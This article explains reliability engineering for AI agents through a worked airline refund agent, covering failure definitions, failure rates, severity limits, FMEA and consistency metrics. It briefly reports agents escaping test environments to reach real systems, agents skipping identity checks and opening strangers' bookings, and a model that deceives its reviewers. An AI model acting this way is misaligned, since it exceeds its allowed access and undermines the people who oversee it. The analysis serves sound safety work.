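# Reliability Engineering for AI Systems

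## What reliability means for a machine-learning system

Reliability engineering studies how dependably a product or system does its job. Engineers first developed its methods for hardware, whose parts break at random or wear out, and later applied them to software as aircraft, reactors and telephone exchanges came to run on it. A reliability engineer estimates how often a system will fail, looks for the causes, and gathers evidence that failures are rare enough for the system's intended use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) distinguishes the reliability of AI, where the deployed AI system may itself fail, from the use of machine learning to predict failures in other equipment.

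### Function, conditions and period

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of demands. A demand is one occasion on which someone calls on the system to do its job. The definition in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology took from an international standard, has the same three parts: function, conditions and period. (NIST is now revising the framework to which that text belongs.)

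Nobody can check a claim that a system is "99.9 per cent reliable" unless it states the conditions of use. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another.

For AI, the system is often an agent built on a language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts using huge collections of text; no programmer writes the rules. To produce an answer, the software usually draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent puts the model in a loop with software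 tools. The model's output names an action, such as a database query, ordinary code carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes agents as planning and taking autonomous actions that affect real systems. An operator therefore depends on the model, tools, data, permissions and human oversight together, and a reliability figure for the model alone would not cover them all.

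Suppose an airline runs an agent that handles refund requests, 10,000 of them a day. A customer writes in. The agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules and works out what the airline owes. It then pays the refund, refuses it with a reason, or passes the case to a member of staff. That is the function. The conditions might be that customers write in English about tickets they bought directly from the airline, while the booking and payment systems are working normally. The period could be a single request, a day or a month. Passing on a doubtful case counts as success, and Pan and colleagues likewise count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands over to a person. (An agent that passed on every case would never fail in this sense and would be useless, so the function has to include some limit on handing over.)

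*Moffatt v. Air Canada* arose from this kind of failure, when the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure.

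The refund agent could fail because its lookup tool returns each fare as a bare number, in whatever currency the passenger paid, while its instructions treat every number as US dollars. This mismatch is the fault, and it stays dormant as long as passengers pay in US dollars. When someone who paid 480 Canadian dollars asks for a refund, the agent writes in its working notes that the airline owes 480 US dollars, which is an error. The failure occurs when the airline pays that amount. If the passenger had paid 48,000 yen, the error would have been much larger, but a simple check that holds back any refund above a few thousand dollars would have caught it before any money moved.

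Engineers try to prevent faults or find and remove them. A technique such as the payment check instead tolerates the fault and stops the error from becoming a failure. One system's failure can also be a fault for another system, as when the agent's failure gives the airline's accounting software the wrong figure.

The word "adjudged" matters because identifying the cause takes some judgment. One engineer would blame the lookup tool for leaving out the currency, and another the instructions. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed.

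Whether a failure has happened can also be a matter of judgment. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, which the written specification only describes. If the airline's specification told the agent to refund "the amount shown in the booking record", then the agent followed it and still paid the wrong amount. Avižienis and colleagues class this as a fault in the specification and accept that people may notice such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute it.

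### Failure per demand and failure over time

For a system that waits for requests, the natural measure is the probability of failure per demand, p. Over a long run, p is the number of failures divided by the number of demands. At p = 0.001 and 10,000 requests a day, the refund agent fails 10 times a day on average. If each request fails independently of the others, the daily count will mostly fall between about 4 and 16. The chance of a day with no failures is (1 − 0.001)^10,000, or roughly 0.000045, which is about one day in sixty years.

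Littlewood reports that the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had to meet the same p, 0.001 failures per demand. A reactor protection system acts only when the plant gets into a potentially dangerous state, so years may pass without a demand. The refund agent handles a thousand demands in a few hours. Depending on the number of demands, the same p can mean a failure that never happens in practice or a steady stream of complaints.

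For a system that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers use a failure rate per hour, λ (lambda), instead. If the rate is constant, the probability that the system runs for a time t without failing is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. The refund agent fits this form too if its requests arrive evenly round the clock. Ten failures a day make λ about 0.42 per hour, so the mean time to failure is 2.4 hours. The probability of a clean hour is exp(−0.42), about 0.66, and that of a clean eight-hour shift is below 0.04.

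The formula assumes that the chance of failing in the next hour is the same however long the system has already run. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of its statistics handbook, links this assumption to the flat middle of the "bathtub curve", a plot of failure rate against age. The rate starts high while early defects show up, levels off, and rises again as parts wear out. The refund agent has no parts to wear out, but its failure rate still changes, for example when a storm cancels two hundred flights and leads to unusual requests, or when the airline introduces a new fare class. NIST suggests handling a changing rate by dividing time into weeks or months and giving each its own constant λ. This works well enough for describing past failures, but predicting future ones also requires knowing when the rate will next change.

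Failures can also be correlated. One wrong fare rule may produce forty bad refunds in a morning and none for the rest of the week, and a weekly average does not show this clustering.

### Why learned systems strain the method

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe software as "pure design": it does not rust or crack, so every software failure results from a design fault. In principle, a program that fails on a given input, in a given internal state, will fail every time that input and state recur until someone removes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini still treat failures as random from the user's point of view, because nobody knows which untried inputs would trigger a fault or when the next of them will arrive. In ordinary software, then, the randomness comes mainly from which inputs arrive and when.

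A language model adds randomness of its own. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat it as inherent in agents of this kind: the same task, run twice under identical conditions, can end differently. A little algebra shows what this changes. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of each distinct request in the airline's traffic, and p₁, p₂ and so on the probability that the agent fails on each. Then

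p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

In an idealised ordinary program, the probability of failure on any given request is either 0 or 1. In a language-model agent it can be anywhere in between, so two agents with the same overall failure rate, p = 0.001, can fail in very different ways. One might fail every time on ten particular requests in every 10,000. An engineer who finds those ten can reproduce the failure at will, repair it and confirm the repair. The other might fail once in a thousand tries on any request. It will pass almost any single test, and when a customer reports a failure, an engineer who reruns the request will probably see it succeed.

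Machine-learning systems also often lack a complete specification, because teams use them largely for tasks where nobody can write down the right output for every input. The airline can write its fare rules, but not a rule that maps every message a grieving or angry customer might send to the fare rule that applies. Avižienis and colleagues treated an inadequate specification as a defect that someone might correct, but here the gap is permanent. Pan and colleagues name the lack of an agreed failure definition among the field's main problems. They would also include the model's reasoning in the system's function, so that a right answer reached by an invalid argument counts as a failure. This standard is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may be a rationalization produced after the fact. Unauthorized actions are easier to identify. An agent that opens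 a stranger's booking while processing a correct refund has failed, and a reviewer can find the failure in a log of its actions.

In a conventional program, an engineer can often trace a wrong result to a line of code and change it. A learned model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a wrong result may come from examples that were missing, mislabelled or unlike the cases the system now meets. The effect of those examples is spread across the model's parameters, so there is no line to correct. Engineers may retrain the model, which can make some correct answers wrong, or leave it unchanged and tighten the checks around it.

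All of this makes past success a weaker guide to future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini warn that, even for ordinary digital systems, failure-free operation in one context is usually not enough to infer acceptable operation in a similar one. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but software that handles one input correctly may fail on a similar input. AI systems also change often. The airline edits the agent's instructions, a supplier replaces the model, or another team renames a field in the booking database. Pan and colleagues ask operators to document every such change and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer hold. A month of operation gives the airline a record of 300,000 requests, but if the supplier changed the model on the last day, most of that record describes a system the airline no longer runs.

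The classical definitions still work well enough for machine-learning systems. One can define p, the probability of failure on demand, for a language-model agent and estimate it from a count of failures and demands. But there is less reason to expect last month's p to hold next month.

### Capability, safety and capability limitation

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as average success on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. It differs from reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues note that a highly capable system can be unreliable while a less capable one can be very reliable within a narrow range of work. A web form that refunds only unused, fully flexible tickets is an example of the less capable but reliable kind.

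Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or society, and it is a property of the whole system in its setting. Capability limitation means reducing risk by preventing a system from having a dangerous ability or its users from accessing one.

The refund agent can separate all four. Take a hard request: a ticket across two airlines with one leg already flown. In trials the agent works out the right sum seven times in ten, so it has the capability, but no airline would call it reliable. The airline improves the tools and checks until the agent gets such requests wrong only once in a thousand times, and now it is reliable. By the airline's own deliberate policy, though, the agent pays any card the customer names once the surname and booking reference match. Thieves copy those details from photographs of boarding passes and collect other people's refunds, and the agent carries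 out the policy correctly each time. The system is reliable and unsafe. Meanwhile the model's supplier, worried about hackers, removes the model's ability to write malicious software. That is capability limitation. It may prevent serious harm elsewhere, while the agent's p stays at 0.001 and the thieves still get paid. (A cap on the size of refunds would be a change in the agent's authority, meaning what the airline permits and enables it to do; the model would be just as capable as before.)

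Sources differ on whether reliability includes safety. Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. By safety they mean only that the harm from failures stays within bounds. Avižienis and colleagues treat safety and reliability as separate attributes of a broader property they call dependability, and NIST also lists "safe" separately from "valid and reliable". System-safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson go further and argue that an accident can happen even when every component has worked as its designers required.

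In practice these usages differ less than they seem to, because Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They do so because an average would hide rare catastrophes. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does terrible damage in the remaining 1 per cent could still score highly. The usages still differ, however, because their safety measures check for breaches of constraints set in advance, and the stolen refunds breach none unless the airline had already written one that prohibits them.

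## Stating what must not fail, under which conditions and how often

A testable requirement states which events count as failures, under which conditions the system must work, and how often each kind of failure may happen. If an airline asks its engineers only for a refund agent that is "accurate and trustworthy", no test can show whether they have delivered one. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The airline should write the definition and the envelope before gathering evidence, because a team that has seen its test results can choose wording to fit those results.

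### Deciding what counts as a failure

Companies that test self-driving cars on California roads report every "disengagement", or exit from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues use these events to track four companies, but they warn that a disengagement is not a crash and that the count misses dangerous driving in which no human took over. A company could reduce its disengagements without making its cars safer.

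The airline has a similar choice to make. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, likewise judges failure by what users need. The definition also has to cover failures that happen while the system is reaching a correct result, such as privacy breaches and policy violations.

Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that must verify each caller's identity before it accesses an account. One caller volunteers a booking reference, so the agent skips the check and correctly changes the booking. The caller is the account holder and nobody is harmed, but anyone who guessed a reference could have gained access the same way. A test that checked only the final state of the booking database would pass this agent.

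Even professional test writers can get these definitions wrong. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications.

For the refund agent, the airline might settle on three definitions:

- A wrong answer is a false statement about the fare rules or the customer's request that costs the customer no money.
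- A wrong refund is a payment of the wrong amount or to the wrong person, a refusal of money the airline owes, or a false statement that does cost the customer money.
- A disclosure occurs when the agent shows one customer's data to somebody else who has not passed the identity check.

Costly statements belong with wrong refunds because of cases like Air Canada's. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the discount, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. (A thief who passes the identity check with stolen details falls outside all three definitions if the agent follows the airline's policy. Finding weaknesses in the policy itself is a job for hazard analysis of the whole system.)

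### Severity classes and targets

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity levels from a US military safety standard and assigns a response to each. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. Staff check a sample of marginal failures, and software handles negligible ones. In a trial on synthetic audit documents, fixed rules based on these levels sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. The levels save reading time, but a trial on synthetic documents cannot show whether they match real losses.

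The airline can sort its own failures in the same way and give each class a limit.

| Failure | Severity | Limit per request | At 10,000 requests a day | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Marginal | 1 in 100 | 100 a day | Staff review a sample |
| Wrong refund | Critical | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | A person investigates each one |
| Disclosure | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 100 days | The airline stops the agent |

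These limits reflect what the airline thinks it can bear. If a wrong refund costs $200 on average, ten a day come to about $730,000 a year. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) recommends using customer-satisfaction surveys and an analysis of competing products to help set such objectives. Aviation has long required the worst failures to be the rarest. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), classifies failures from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and Rabanser and colleagues give the target for catastrophic failures as fewer than one per billion flight hours.

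Replacing the table with one average is a common mistake. The three limits add up to about 1.1 per cent, so a manager might ask for an agent that is right 98.9 per cent of the time. Suppose that in each day's 10,000 requests, agent A gives 100 wrong answers and pays 10 wrong refunds, while agent B gives 109 wrong answers and discloses one customer's data. Both fail 110 times and meet the manager's target, but B discloses data a hundred times as often as the airline allows.

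Weighting the failures by severity may not help. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With those weights for the three classes, A's failures add up to 30 and B's to 28.25, so B scores slightly better. B would fail if each class had its own limit.

Limits on outcomes also imply limits on processes. Suppose that in 1 of every 500 requests where the agent skips the identity check, it shows the booking's data to someone other than the owner. If the agent skips the check once in 1,000 requests, it will disclose data once in 500,000, which is twice the limit. The airline might therefore allow one skipped check in 10,000 requests, which uses a fifth of the disclosure limit and leaves the rest for other causes. Skipped checks are also easier to count than disclosures, since at that rate about one a day would appear in the log.

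The limits apply to the whole service, and the model is only part of it. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) gives the example of a call-forwarding service whose customers will accept 200 failures per million calls. The telephone network causes 95 of these, the operating system 4 and the hardware 1, so the new software may cause only 100. The airline's limit for wrong refunds is 1,000 per million requests. If errors in the booking records cause 200 and the payment processor causes 100, the agent may cause at most 700.

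### The operating envelope and the operational profile

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and surroundings that the airline's claim covers. Pan and colleagues would also include expected changes and hostile conditions. For the refund agent, the airline could keep its earlier conditions (English, direct bookings, working systems) and add that some customers will lie or paste in text meant to manipulate the model. While the booking or payment system is down, the agent would have to pass requests to staff.

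Within the envelope, some demands are far more common than others. An operational profile lists every operation a system performs and the probability of each. Musa gives the profile of the same call-forwarding service, which he adapted from a project at AT&T. Of the service's operations, 15 per cent are fax calls, 0.05 per cent add a subscriber, and one in a million is a recovery from a hardware failure.

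To build a profile, Musa and Williams list everyone and everything that can start an operation, including other systems and maintenance staff. They then list the operations, have experts review the list, find out how often each operation occurs, and divide each rate by the total. This takes about half a staff hour per operation. They illustrate the benefit with a system that performs task A 90 per cent of the time and task B 10 per cent. Each task has ten faults, and the team has ten hours to fix them at one fault an hour. Splitting the time equally leaves five faults in each task, so the average weighted by use is 5. Spending nine hours on A and one on B leaves one fault in A and nine in B, which lowers the weighted average to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

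The airline's records might show this mix of requests: unused flexible tickets 45 per cent, unused restricted tickets 25, flights the airline cancelled 15, questions about earlier requests 10, partly used tickets 4, and bereavement or medical claims 1. Suppose the agent makes a wrong refund in 3 of every 1,000 cancelled-flight requests and in 0.5 of every 1,000 others. Its overall error rate is 0.15 × 0.003 + 0.85 × 0.0005, or about 0.9 in 1,000, which is within the limit. When a storm raises the share of cancelled-flight requests to 60 per cent, the same agent makes 2 wrong refunds in every 1,000 requests. The airline should state a separate limit for such days or plan to bring in more staff.

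Frequency alone is a poor guide to how much to test rare but important operations. If testers divided 10,000 test cases strictly by Musa's profile, recovery from a hardware failure would probably get none, so Musa also considers how critical each operation is.

It is debatable whether anyone can write such a profile for an AI agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent has no fixed distribution of demands, because it may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) instead calls for an explicit profile, because reliability depends on use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats the profile as a probability distribution over every possible input. Nobody could write out that distribution for free text, but the airline can use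 last year's messages as a sample from it. Rabanser and colleagues' objection is much stronger for an assistant that browses the web than for a refund agent with a few tools and a long record of requests.

The probability of fraud is hard to determine, because thieves change their methods once one stops working. The FAA faces a similar difficulty with some cabin safety equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine their probability. For that equipment, it accepts particular design features or specific demonstrations instead of the usual analysis. The airline could likewise require that the booking tool open only the verified customer's records, however often anyone attacks it.

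Teams sometimes write the envelope after the tests. Suppose the agent makes 50 wrong refunds in 20,000 test requests, or 1 in 400, and 35 of them are among the 800 requests involving partly used tickets. If the team then declares such tickets out of scope, 15 errors remain in 19,200 requests, about 1 in 1,300, and the agent seems to meet its limit. The exclusion is legitimate only if the live system sends those tickets, about 400 a day, to staff. The team also needs fresh tests, because it chose the exclusion by looking at the old ones.

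### Counting the cases the agent hands over

Because a justified handover counts as a success, an agent can meet a requirement that has no limit on handovers by handing over most requests. Pan and colleagues do not propose such a limit. Suppose an agent hands over 9,500 of the day's 10,000 requests and makes 5 wrong refunds among the 500 it completes. Its rate of wrong refunds is 1 in 2,000 requests, well within the limit for wrong refunds, although the rate among the requests it completes is 1 in 100.

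The airline can close the loophole by capping handovers at 10 per cent of requests over a month. At six minutes a case, a thousand cases a day take 100 hours of staff time, so the cap should depend on how many people the airline employs. The airline should also list the cases that the agent must hand over, such as those with conflicting rules or, as in Rabanser and colleagues' example, refunds above $500. An agent that pays a $700 refund without handing the case over has then failed, even if the amount is right. Getting a model to recognise doubtful cases is a separate design problem.

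The full requirement now fits in a sentence:

> The agent gives a wrong answer in at most 1 in 100 requests, makes a wrong refund in at most 1 in 1,000, discloses another customer's data in at most 1 in 1,000,000, and hands over at most 10 per cent of requests. These limits apply to customers writing in English about tickets bought directly from the airline, when the booking and payment systems are working and the mix of requests is the same as last year's.

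A tester can check each part of this, though proving the one-in-a-million limit takes far more evidence than proving the others.

### Four levels at which failures arise

Once the airline knows which failures matter, its engineers have to work out how those failures could happen. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four diagnostic levels.

1. **Component.** The model, data, retrieval software or a tool fails. For example, the agent receives last year's fare rules.
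2. **Operational loop.** Each output looks plausible, but the cycle of planning, acting and checking goes wrong. The payment tool is slow to reply, the agent tries again, and the customer receives two refunds.
3. **Agent conduct.** The agent's actions break a rule about authorization, honesty, privacy, safety, reversibility or oversight, as when it opens a stranger's booking.
4. **Network or governance.** The failure comes from the way several agents work together or from the way people supervise them. One agent tells another that a customer is "verified" when nobody has checked. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which, in some hierarchies, authorization violations rose as agents delegated through longer chains, even while they completed more tasks.

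A single incident can involve several levels. In cybersecurity evaluations during 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and reached real systems. Pan and colleagues place finding a way out at the component level, failing to stop at the loop level, the unauthorized effects at the conduct level and the weak oversight at the governance level. Two engineers could also reasonably assign the double refund to different levels, one blaming the slow tool and the other the repeated attempt. The levels therefore work better as a checklist for finding causes than as categories for counting failures.

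### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for going through possible failures before they happen. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes six steps. A team breaks the system down into functions, lists the ways each could fail, looks for causes, traces the effects, scores the risk and proposes remedies. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by adding the diagnostic level and the signals that would reveal each failure. Five rows for the refund agent might look like this:

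| Failure mode | Level | Cause | Warning signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes an old fare rule | Component | The rule library still holds last year's version | Staff correct more answers after a rule change | Remove old versions; rerun known cases after each change |
| Pays the wrong amount | Component | The lookup tool leaves out the currency | The payment differs from a separate calculation | Block payments that do not match |
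| Pays twice | Operational loop | The agent repeats a slow payment request | Two payment requests for one ticket | Payment system accepts one refund per ticket |
| Shows a stranger's booking | Agent conduct | The agent skips the identity check and has access to every booking | The log shows a booking opened before a check | Booking tool opens only verified customers' records |
| Pays an unverified customer | Network or governance | A second agent relies on the first agent's summary | A payment has no identity record | Payment system looks up the original check |

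In the scoring step, the team rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. Like an average, this product can hide a severe but unlikely failure. Suppose the team scores from 1 to 10 and gives disclosure 10, 1 and 4, for a product of 40. An old fare rule with scores of 3, 7 and 2 ranks higher, at 42. The airline would do better to rank failures by severity class first.

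*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, an extension of failure mode and effects analysis that usually ranks failures by severity and probability. The paper's AI example is a model that learns during training to deceive its human reviewers, with a likelihood given only as "low but non-zero". A ranking based on such a vague estimate is largely guesswork.

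According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, FMEA considers one component failure at a time, so it can also miss combinations of failures and unsafe interactions between parts that are all working. Pan and colleagues' upper levels direct analysts to some of those interactions, but analysts still assess them one table row at a time.

### Why targets should rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. Programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants, despite the assistants' mistakes, because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

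If the agent proposes wrong refunds at a rate p and a reviewer catches a share c of them, the airline pays wrong refunds at the rate p × (1 − c). To stay within the airline's limit of 1 wrong refund in 1,000 requests, the agent can propose a wrong refund once in 100 requests if the reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, but only once in 1,000 if there is no reviewer.

The calculation depends heavily on c. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, among the conditions that affect whether anyone detects a failure. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct refunds may barely read the next one. If c falls to 50 per cent, the agent can be wrong on at most one request in 500. The airline can estimate c by adding known errors to the review queue.

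Review also has to happen before an action takes effect. A clerk who reads the conversation an hour later may recover a mistaken payment, but cannot undo the disclosure of someone's travel plans to a stranger. If staff approve only payments, the agent and its tools must therefore meet the disclosure limit on their own from the first day.

Pan and colleagues advise operators to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's and to restrict its access as they would an untrusted software account's. They would require a person to confirm irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in real use. The airline could begin by letting the agent pay refunds of up to $50 on its own, and raise the amount only after the agent has met the stricter limit while staff still check its work.

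## Measuring reliability with repeated runs, altered conditions and longer tasks

Most benchmark results give an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completes correctly when it tries each one once. One try per task cannot show whether a failure is repeatable or random, so testers run every task several times. They can also change the conditions between runs and use longer tasks, which give the agent more chances to make a mistake.

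### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

Testers average each score over all the tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version of the code works. It does not suit the refund agent, because each customer gets only one answer.

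Suppose the airline tries two new agents on 100 test requests, and both are 80 per cent accurate. Agent A solves the same 80 requests every time and never solves the other 20. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of solving each request every time it tries.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | 1 | 0.36 |

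B looks almost perfect on pass@5 and poor on pass^5. The airline would probably do better with A, because its engineers can find the 20 requests that A gets wrong and send requests of that type to staff. They can't do this with B, because its failures aren't confined to one type of request.

The table's last row is a consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. It is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They illustrate it with an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, under the same policy. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the consistency for that request is 0.04.

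A tester never knows p, only the observed success rate in K runs, which is written p̂. Using p̂ in the formula makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. On average the result is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For agent B, the observed score is 0.36 + 0.64/5, or 0.49, with five runs and 0.57 with three. Both are above the unbiased value of 0.36. With five runs, for example, B passes every run on about a third of the tasks by luck, and those tasks look perfectly consistent. A tester can remove the bias by multiplying the observed score by the number of runs, K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. For B with five runs, (5 × 0.488 − 1)/4 gives 0.36.

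Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser's team publishes its scores, says the team chose the uncorrected formula to describe the runs it had observed. That is reasonable for a research comparison, but an airline wants to know about future runs. The team's first formula had a different flaw. It scored a task zero if its runs disagreed at all, so B would have scored about 0.33. The team corrected this after several readers noticed it. The range of 30 to 75 per cent for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, dates from before the correction. The current scores, averaged over two benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

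### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks |
| Consistency | Action mix | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
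| Consistency | Action order | 1 minus the average share of actions that differ between two runs' sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and tool calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields and changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
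| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
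| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among runs with a violation |

Two runs can have the same mix of actions but a different order. In one run the refund agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules and pays. In another it reads the rules, looks up the booking and pays. The action mix is identical, so that score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three actions, so the order score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The customer would not notice the difference, but order would matter to an auditor who has to check that the agent always verifies identity before opening a booking. The resource score is based on relative spread. If the same request costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the relative spread is 0.5 and the score is exp(−0.5),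 about 0.61.

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent when its tools fail scores 0.9. Dividing by normal accuracy is meant to avoid penalising a weak agent twice for low accuracy.

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and it discriminates well if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the refund agent reports 80 per cent confidence on every request and gets 80 per cent right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which refunds to check. If it discriminated well, staff could check the tenth of refunds with the lowest confidence, even if the percentages were wrong. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence,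 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 for success or 0 for failure, so confident mistakes raise the score most.

An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Pan and colleagues would add two more dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world. Recoverability is a system's ability to return to a good state after an error, and governability is people's ability to control the system.

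### How the experiment worked

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. The GAIA questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and an answer has to match the answer key. An agent succeeds at a τ-bench task if the booking database ends up in the right state.

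Their protocol has five parts:

- They run each task five times. Where a model allows it, they set its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to zero.
- A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- Software makes tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent. Most of these faults are timeouts, server errors and refused connections.
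- Other software changes the format of the data. A field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
- After each task the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o reads the log for errors and broken rules.

Three of the models show the range of results on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

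| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Action mix | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Action order | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resources | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Prompt | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
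| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Overall, without safety | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench gives the agent fewer ways to go wrong. Princeton's figures, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent for accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability.

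Part of this contrast comes from the scales. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, so Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.76 on outcome consistency while solving a fifth of the tasks. A score that starts at 0.70 has little room to rise. The gap between accuracy and reliability is smaller when each is measured by its distance from a perfect score. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 48 per cent and the reliability score's distance from perfect fell by about 40 per cent. This is one pair of models on 26 tasks, so it does not refute the general finding, but it shows that how far reliability appears to lag depends partly on the scale used.

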